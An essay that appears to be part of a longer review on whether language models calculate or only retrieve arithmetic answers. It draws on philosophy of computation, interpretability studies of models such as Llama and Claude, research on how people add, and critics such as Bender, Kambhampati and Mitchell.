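In *Computing Mechanisms*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2007) defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to turn strings of symbols into other strings by a general rule. The rule has to cover all relevant inputs, and the output has to depend on the input. We explain how the mechanism does this by describing its parts, what each part is for and how they fit together. Piccinini rejects the idea that computational explanation is just a kind of causal explanation.

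Because the mechanism has a function, it can malfunction. A broken calculator that gives 85 for 36+59 has miscomputed the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that a purely causal account has trouble with this case, since it implies that the calculator has correctly computed some other mathematical function.

Piccinini also counts simple calculators as computing, although they accept only numbers up to a certain length. By that standard, a model can compute even if it cannot add arbitrarily long numbers. He also counts most neural networks, but in 2007 he thought typical ones could not be broken down into simpler computations. The research on arithmetic suggests that some can be, since Llama forms 14 before it produces "February".

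Piccinini considers lookup tables a borderline case and thinks that whether they compute may be debatable or even a matter of stipulation. A complete table of sums follows the rule of addition within its range. A table of random answers follows no rule shorter than the table itself, but Piccinini allows a program to count as its own rule when the rule can't be stated any other way.

Piccinini says that logic gates perform trivial computations, and that engineers build computers by wiring them together. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so a table with four lines describes it completely. If a table with four lines computes, even trivially, it is hard to see why a table with a million lines would not.

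On this view, lookup and computation differ only in degree. Piccinini describes a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers column by column, passing the carry along. A single table of all the sums would need 16 × 16 = 256 entries. The circuit can instead use a table for one column four times, and that table has only 8 entries because it covers two binary digits and a carry. Both methods give the same answers, but the circuit relies less on stored entries and more on how its parts are connected.

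Piccinini later added that a computation must be able to run on different physical materials. Maley (2023) objects in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that this requirement either counts too many systems as computing or excludes the brain's own computations. The objection matters less for language models, because developers can move them from one kind of chip to another.

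### Getting out more than was stored

Gallistel and King (2009), in *Memory and the computational brain*, are more critical of tables. They start with lookup tables as the simplest architecture, then add a memory for the machine's current state, and then registers that store values. They object to the size of tables, which must contain every answer in advance. A compact procedure produces answers as they are needed and can take far less information to specify than a list of everything it can produce.

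The gap widens as numbers get longer. Allowing operands up to 9,999 instead of 999 makes a full addition table 100 times as large, but the school method still needs only its 200 entries.

Gallistel and King also argue that neural networks lack a memory with addresses, where a procedure could write a value and read it later. A critical review, *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), replies that it is unclear whether the mechanisms known to neuroscience are too weak to explain cognition. Either way, transformers have something close to such a memory in the residual stream, where attention heads can fetch information from particular positions.

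### Can any network implement any algorithm?

If we can match a system's states to an algorithm however we like, we can find computation almost anywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock appears to run a circuit that flips a bit at every step. Causal accounts exclude the rock because the sun, not the rock's previous state, causes each new temperature.

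That answer is not enough for neural networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under five conditions, there is always a translation that makes a network implement any given algorithm for its task:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
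- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose a network has stored a million sums. If its state is different for every pair of operands, a translation can label a state "carry 1" whenever the units digits add up to 10 or more. If the translation is flexible enough, it can also match every intervention on the carry to some change in the network. The network then counts as doing school addition, even though the translation determines which sums carry. A flexible probe creates the same problem if it learns to add the operands itself.

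Geiger and colleagues give a smaller example, in which the task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. One circuit compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. Another goes straight from the four shapes to the final answer, and also records whether the first pair matches but doesn't use that record. A translation can still recover whether the second pair matches from the record and the final answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "alike", the second pair must match too. Under this translation, the second circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm.

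The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, on completing sentences in which one person gives something to another. They trained a neural network with several layers to serve as the translation, and interventions based on it produced the predicted name 100% of the time.

But these translations had a low success rate when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in their training data. The researchers also tried linear translations, which only rotate or reflect the space of activations. In the model they followed through training, these came close to a perfect match only at the end, improving roughly as the model itself did. Linear translations are not a complete safeguard, because they sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way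 to decide how complex a translation may be.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their broad definition of implementation. They reply that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. To explain how a system works, a translation has to predict what the system will do in cases not used to find it. They think this is more likely when the translation follows the system's own way of storing information, which may be why linear translations have worked well.

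The Llama study does well by this standard, because its linear translations also predicted the results of swaps between tasks, even though the researchers had not fitted them to those swaps. Someone who labelled the states of a memorised table one by one could not use the labels for earlier sums to predict the label for the next.

Another reply is to restrict the translation directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson and Piccinini (2024) require that a physical state reveal no more about the rest of the computation than the computational state it stands for does. In the relabelled table, the state for 36+59 stands for "carry 1" but reveals the whole answer, 95, so the restriction rules out that translation.

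### Scoring the mechanisms

These accounts suggest five criteria for computation. A general rule should work for inputs absent from training. If the mechanism has intermediate variables, swapping their values should change the answer in the predicted way. Some rule should govern how the parts combine. A mechanism for adding should be usable wherever a task requires addition. Storage should grow more slowly than the number of problems.

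| | Memorised phase of small networks | Clock | Heuristic neurons | Claude's digit features | Shared Llama module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | No: it does badly on new sums | Yes: it solves nearly all the sums kept out of training | Probably: one rule covers thousands of sums | Probably: they work in texts with no written sum | Probably: the same neurons respond at regular intervals across all sums |
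| Swappable intermediate results | Unknown: nobody has located any | Partly: removing the waves does damage, but that is not a swap | Partly: swapping the units-digit neurons worked in 51% of cases | Yes: a swap changed 1995 to 1998 | Yes: 14 moved from a month question into a plain sum |
| Rule for combining parts | Unknown: nobody has located the entries | Yes: the formulas for adding angles | Partly: their support adds up, but the rules have gaps | Partly: last digit and rough size fix the answer, but the merging is less clear | Mostly: the neurons' outputs add up to roughly the right angle |
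| Reuse across tasks | Not tested: one task | Not tested: one task | Partly: symbols, code and words share some neurons | Yes: sums, tables and citations | Yes: sums, months, weekdays and hours |
| Compact storage | No: each extra sum needs more weight | Yes: a few circles cover the whole table | Unclear: 3,200 neurons serve about 90,000 pairs | Probably: 100 digit pairs give the last digit of any sum | Probably: the neurons' responses repeat |

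The memorised phase and the Clock are the clearest cases, and they occur in the same network at different times. The Llama module meets more of the criteria than the heuristic neurons, although some of those neurons may belong to similar groups that researchers have not yet identified. If the transcoder had created the digit pairs, Claude's scores for swaps and reuse would still hold, but its score for storage would not.

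Storage is the hardest criterion to apply. The 28 neurons have three sets of 4,096 weights each, or 344,064 weights in all. That is more than 34 for each of the 10,000 sums, so the small number of neurons doesn't show that the mechanism is compact. Better evidence is that the neurons' responses repeat at regular intervals, which we wouldn't expect from a store of unrelated answers. A direct test would compare models trained on different ranges of numbers to see whether the mechanism grows as fast as the number of sums.

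### Four small tables instead of one large one

The hardest mechanisms to classify use stored entries but combine them. Suppose a machine adds numbers up to 999 with four small tables, one each for the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. A table for remainders after division by 10 has 10 × 10 entries, one for each pair of remainders that the operands can have. Altogether the tables have

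2² + 5² + 10² + 100² = 4 + 25 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,129 entries

instead of a million. To add 347 and 285, the machine looks up each pair of remainders:

| Divide by | 347 leaves | 285 leaves | The table gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 47 | 85 | 32 |

The answer must therefore end in 32. The three smaller tables add no information, since any number ending in 32 is even, ends in 2 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. They would be useful only as a check against noise, which is present in a network's signals.

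Twenty possible sums end in 32, from 32 to 1,932. To choose between them, the machine needs an estimate of the answer's size that is off by less than 50. Adding only the hundreds digits is not precise enough. For example, 347+285 and 301+231 both have hundreds digits of 3 and 2 and answers ending in 32, but the first sum is 632 and the second is 532. The machine needs either a finer estimate or a carry, which is a record that 47+85 goes past 100 while 1+31 does not.

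A machine with larger tables can use a rougher estimate. With only the table for division by 10, it needs 100 entries, but its estimate has to be within 5 of the correct answer. With a full table, it needs no estimate. A machine that gets the remainders right but estimates poorly should make errors of exactly 100, like Llama's answers of 114 instead of 14 after some swaps.

The count of 10,129 entries leaves out some storage. If each number is a single token, as in Llama, the machine also has to store the four remainders of each of the 1,000 possible operands, which takes 4,000 entries. It also has to combine the results, which it could do with a 2,000-entry table that pairs each of the 100 possible endings with each of the 20 possible hundreds. Apart from whatever produces the estimate, the whole machine would then consist of tables with 16,129 entries in total, less than 2% of the number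 in the full table.

None of these tables contains the fact that 347+285 is 632. The machine reduces the operands to remainders, looks up each pair of remainders in the right table, and uses the results to find the answer in the last table. The computing therefore lies mainly in how the tables are connected. Piccinini makes a similar point about his binary adder, which fails if the carry reaches the next column too late, even when every component works. If each table performs a trivial computation, as a logic gate does, the connected tables perform a less trivial one.

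Circles can reduce the storage further. A table for remainders after division by 100 needs an entry for each of the 10,000 pairs, but a circle needs only 100 positions because the same rule for adding angles works for every pair. The four circles need 2 + 5 + 10 + 100 = 117 positions instead of 10,129 table entries. A machine with circles relies more on a rule and less on memory than one with tables, but both have to combine partial results to get the answer. The dispute over whether Claude stores digit pairs or rotates a circle is therefore more about how it computes than whether it does.

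### How people add 6 and 9

Many adults feel that they know 6+9 is 15 without working it out. There are at most 121 multiplication facts to learn from 0×0 to 10×10, and psychologists have long thought that adults answer most such problems from memory.

Much of the evidence on how people do simple addition comes from response times. In 1978, Mark Ashcraft and John Battaglia reported that adults' response times rose more steeply with the size of the sum than they would if adults were counting up in equal steps. They proposed that adults search a network of stored facts, in which larger sums take longer to reach.

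Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager (1984) explained how children might combine memory with counting. In their model, a child associates each problem with several answers, some of them wrong, and each association has its own strength. If one association is strong enough, the child states that answer. Otherwise the child counts, for example on their fingers. Practice strengthens the association with the right answer, so the child gradually relies more on memory.

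Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot challenged this account in 2013 by testing adults on the sums they seem most likely to know by heart, those with operands from 1 to 4. Response times still rose steadily with the size of each operand. Barrouillet and Thevenot argue that adults may still be counting, or moving along a mental number line, too fast to notice. Supporters of retrieval can reply that people have practised smaller sums more often or confuse them less with other sums.

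Language models' better results with common numbers are ambiguous in the same way. Researchers can at least swap a language model's internal states, which they cannot do with a person.

We can describe what a person does with 36+59 without settling this dispute. Someone who recalls that 6+9 is 15 and carries the 1 has calculated the answer, even if every single-digit sum came from memory, while someone who remembers 95 from yesterday's worksheet has only recalled it.

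## What the findings mean for the view that models only retrieve

Critics who write that a language model only retrieves may mean that it recalls stored answers, that it applies a patchwork of narrow rules, or that it calculates without understanding. People often treat these claims as one, but the evidence from arithmetic bears on each differently.

### Who holds which view

The best-known phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". This sounds like a claim about mechanism, but the paper is also about meaning, and warns that people tend to "impute meaning where there is none". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the critique fails on some readings and holds on others, and that the confusion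 persists because nobody defined the critique clearly.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who is closely associated with the word "retrieval", calls language models "n-gram models on steroids" that perform "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous few in its training text. But Kambhampati does not think models store finished answers. He writes that they rebuild text word by word and "can't even guarantee memorizing complete answers". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he places approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching.

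The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suspects that models rely on narrow rules. Her *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) discusses a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found neurons in it that follow very local rules, such as one that updates three squares if a player has just moved to A4 and two particular squares nearby are occupied. Mitchell thinks that similar "bags of heuristics" probably underlie arithmetic in transformers, and that they make models brittle when a situation is new enough. She adds that people probably use a mix of heuristics and abstract models too.

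None of these critics claims that a model stores an answer for every sum. The purest version of that idea is Blockhead, a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which answers every question from a massive table. The 2021 guess that GPT-3 remembered common sums from the internet comes close to that idea.

### Stored answers

There is strong evidence that models do not rely on stored answers for short sums. Models can add pairs of numbers that were absent from their training, and researchers can move an intermediate sum from one question to another. A table of finished answers would contain no intermediate sums to move. A model may still recall a few well-known sums, as GPT-3 seems to have done.

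Approximate retrieval is harder to test, because it is unclear what retrieving a sum approximately would involve. Suppose a model has stored 35+59=94 and 37+59=96 but has never seen 36+59. If it copies either neighbour's answer, it is wrong by 1. If it blends the two memories, it supports 94 and 96 but not 95, which is a separate token, unless the model represents 95 as lying between them. Finding the number in between is interpolation, which is already a simple calculation. An n-gram model, which relies on counts of word sequences, doesn't solve the problem either. If it has never seen "36+59=", it has to fall back on a shorter sequence such as "59=", which could be followed by the sum of 59 and any other number.

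Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, extend the retrieval view to models that write out long chains of steps. Developers train these models on attempts that an external checker has marked as correct, which the researchers describe as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". They use multiplication to show why developers have to repeat the process: a model trained on problems of one size quickly gets worse at guessing the answers to larger ones. They say "the jury is still out" on whether such models go beyond approximate retrieval.

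"Compiling" is a good word for what happened to the small network that learned to multiply while researchers gradually removed the written steps from its training data. A compiled program still calculates, but it doesn't show its steps. The network solved multiplication problems it had never seen, so training had not turned the steps into a list of answers.

### Narrow rules

The evidence partly supports the claim that models rely on narrow rules. Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled do not fire for every sum that fits their rule. GPT-4 added far less accurately in base 9 than in base 10, and models that add well in digits often fail when the same sums are written in words.

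Kambhampati's main test has the same logic as the test in base 9. He and his colleagues gave models planning problems about stacking blocks, then renamed the objects and actions without changing the problems. Renaming does not affect standard planning programs, but GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems with the ordinary names and only one with the new names. OpenAI's later model o1-preview solved 587 with the ordinary names and 317 with the new ones, so it depended on familiar names much less than GPT-4 did, but still depended on them.

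Merullo and colleagues place arithmetic on a continuum between reciting text and reasoning. They point out that a model can draw a new inference while remembering the rules of inference from its training. Their edit damaged the model's arithmetic, and they take this as evidence of "idiosyncratic, narrowly-used structures". But the damage is equally consistent with a general procedure that the model rarely uses.

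The addition module in Llama 3.1 8B is the best evidence against the claim that models only retrieve. Mitchell doubts that the Othello network's rules amount to an abstract model, partly because they could not easily be adapted to a larger board. Llama's addition neurons, by contrast, serve several tasks, but the model is poor at taking remainders. A model can therefore have a fairly general mechanism for one step and a narrow one for the next.

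### Calculating without understanding

Some critics could accept all the findings about addition and still deny that models understand it. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) defines meaning as a relationship between linguistic form and something external to language, and concludes that a model of how words are distributed in text has "nothing like understanding". On this definition, a model could add every pair of numbers correctly, by a method researchers had traced neuron by neuron, and still not understand "95", because nothing connects the token to anything outside the text. A pocket calculator also adds correctly, and few people would say it understands numbers. Evidence about arithmetic circuits cannot refute this argument, because it depends on how meaning is defined and not on how the model computes.

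But arithmetic can test predictions that people attach to the definition. According to a comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Alexander Koller claimed in a 2020 paper that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". That year, GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition right in a test that wrote the problems in digits and included solved examples in the prompt. Someone who made that prediction can give it up and still keep the definition.

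Other writers separate reasoning from understanding. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) accepts that newer models reason but denies that they understand or know anything "in the philosophically demanding sense", which requires mental states.

### Knowing the sum and missing the mistake

Kambhampati also requires more than a right answer for something to count as reasoning. He writes that finding a shortcut is not reasoning unless the system can establish from first principles that its hunch is correct. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler kind of checking in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model read a short word problem with a worked solution and had to judge whether the solution was valid. A model succeeded only if it accepted the correct version of a solution and rejected the version with a mistake.

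The four models often detected a mistake that made the solution inconsistent, such as "5+8=16" followed by "Jane has 13 apples". Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded on about 60% of these pairs, and a version of it trained for mathematics succeeded on about 99%. But when the solution repeated the mistake, so that 5+8=16 and Jane had 16 apples, Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded on only 12.4% and usually classified the wrong solution as valid. The other three models also did poorly. Yet all four gave the right answer every time when they had to complete the same sums.

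The researchers traced the failure to attention heads that compare the digits of the calculated result with those of the final answer. These "consistency heads" are in the lower and middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers. The models therefore compared the two written numbers before they had computed the correct sum.

To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues took Qwen's state from layer 22, where the correct result was available, and added it to layer 1 at the next digit's position. Success on repeated mistakes rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the inconsistent solutions. The model could evidently make the comparison when it had the result early enough.

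The study does not help decide whether these models calculate or look up sums. It used pairs of single digits that add up to 10 or more, and any of the models could have stored all 45 of them. It does show that a model can produce a correct result and fail to use it when judging the same sum. We would expect a person who understands addition to object to 5+8=16, so an addition mechanism alone does not seem to be enough for understanding. Claude similarly failed to connect one ability with another when it wrongly described how it had added 36 and 59.

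The models in *The Validation Gap* could do every sum they failed to check. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports a related weakness on school word problems. When one model judged another's answers, its explicit verdict was much less informative than the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of the answer. The paper attributes this to models being unable to reliably judge solutions to problems they cannot reliably solve.

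Models can develop parts that check answers, though. In a model trained on a single reasoning task, *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) found that removing as few as three attention heads could disable verification. It also reports similar components in a general reasoning model from DeepSeek. A model that writes out its own calculation before judging someone else's can also avoid the timing problem, because it can use the result in later tokens.

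### Mechanisms as signs of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, define understanding differently, as grasping how a thing's parts are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different descriptions of the same thing, and understanding of the state of the world when it connects facts about things. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and learns a compact circuit that unites them.

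Their main example of principled understanding is the small network that learned modular addition. They argue that it meets, in functional terms, the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. The trigonometric identities it uses are true, they bring all the sums under one principle, and the network can apply them to sums that were not in its training data.

They also reply to Mitchell and Kambhampati. They accept that language models have trouble discovering a new principle while working on a problem, which they call a lack of fluid understanding. But they argue that a procedure fixed during training can still be "crystallized" understanding, just as a practised skill is part of a person's intelligence.

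A pocket calculator is a problem for this account, because its adding circuit also uses one compact principle for all sums. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that engineers built the principle into the calculator, whereas the network learned its principle in training. But then understanding depends on how a system got its mechanism. If someone copied the network's weights into a new chip, the chip would add in exactly the same way without having gone through any training.

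A reviewer of Beckmann and Queloz's paper raised another objection, about the Othello network. A suitable program could detect jet streams in the state of a climate model, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the Othello network represents the board in a simple form that resembles the board's layout, and that changing this representation changes the network's moves. Similarly, linear methods can find the sum in Llama, and swapping it changes the answer. This is good evidence that Llama represents the sum, but weaker evidence of understanding, because changing the winds in a climate model would change its forecast too.

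*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* describes a language model as a fixed mapping from each context to the probabilities of the next token, and attributes its reasoning-like output to statistical regularities rather than reasoning. This description is accurate but incomplete. A program that adds three-digit numbers is also a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, whether it carries digits or looks up the sums in a table, so we can't tell from the mapping which method it uses. Researchers examined the insides of language models to answer that question about them.

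Beckmann and Queloz concede much to the critics. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of memorised text, shallow shortcuts and principled circuits, which work largely in isolation from one another. Less reliable mechanisms can override a sound circuit. In research on syllogisms, for example, a circuit handled the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms made the model less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were implausible. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that whatever understanding a model has does not justify the trust we would give to a mind that relies on a few unifying principles.

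### Is retrieval the simpler explanation?

Kambhampati ends his 2024 essay by arguing, on grounds of simplicity, that models are already so good at approximate retrieval that "we don't need to ascribe questionable reasoning/planning capabilities to them". Beckmann and Queloz say that the most parsimonious view is that models understand nothing, but they argue that the evidence has made this view untenable.

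Whether retrieval is simpler depends on whether we count the process or the storage. To use a full table of three-digit sums, the model only has to match the question and read off the answer. But the table holds a million answers from 0 to 1,998, at about 11 bits each, so it takes about 11 million bits. School addition needs only a 200-entry table for single digits. Each entry takes four bits for the digit and one for the carry, so the table takes about 1,000 bits and is about 11,000 times smaller. The process is more complicated, though, because the model also has to line up the digits and pass the carry along.

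Training seems to favor two kinds of simplicity at different times. The small networks that grokked modular addition started with the table, which was quicker to learn, and ended with the solution that needed smaller weights. A large language model has room for either, so we have to examine the model to find out which it uses, rather than assume it uses the simpler one.

Defenders of the retrieval view can reply that their default was always about the burden of proof, not storage. They hold that people who credit a model with a richer ability should have to show that it has one. In a 1976 warning quoted by Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent". He suggested a neutral name such as "G0034". The same caution applies to a neuron that researchers have labelled "result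 between 150 and 180".

The view that models only retrieve is persuasive when the only evidence is a set of correct answers. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Many of the earlier problems were probably in its training data.

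For short sums, models' accuracy on new pairs of numbers and experiments that swap intermediate results are enough evidence to reject the view that models only retrieve stored answers. They are not enough to show that a model uses one general algorithm, and still less that it understands numbers. Failures don't prove that models only retrieve, either. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* argues that individual failures cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, and that small, contained problems are the way to show that it has one.

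People who favour retrieval also need to define it narrowly enough to test. If it covers remembering rules, combining them and interpolating between examples, no result about arithmetic could count against it. Kambhampati's renaming test avoids this problem by checking a prediction that could fail. That prediction has partly failed, since o1-preview produced 317 correct plans.

### How far the findings reach

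Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, working on sums whose answer is a single token. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that the failures of smaller open models may not occur in the latest commercial ones, whose inner workings are trade secrets. The mechanisms that produce correct answers may also differ. Gemma 4 12B relies much less on Fourier features than Llama does, so a larger model might add in a way nobody has described.

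AI systems also helped solve open problems in mathematics in 2026. An OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in May, Quanta Magazine reports. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic had found with Claude (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The models could not have recalled proofs that did not yet exist, but these results don't show how a model does sums.

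Arithmetic is also unusual because a short rule gives every answer. A model can work out 95 from 36 and 59, but it has to remember the capital of France because the word "France" doesn't determine the answer. Most requests fall somewhere between these cases. Evidence from arithmetic can therefore refute the claim that models only retrieve, but it cannot show how much of their other output is recall.

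Circuits may also explain a model's correct answers better than its errors, which critics often rely on. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this difference arises only because errors are rare. They looked for a circuit that a Gemma model uses to answer multiple-choice science questions, using a set of questions of which the model got 38.4% wrong. The circuit still reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

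Finally, a model that can add reliably can still get a word problem wrong by using the wrong numbers. Mitchell describes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44+58+88=190. Researchers at Apple found that models did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis and answers 185 has done the arithmetic correctly but included a number that doesn't affect the total.
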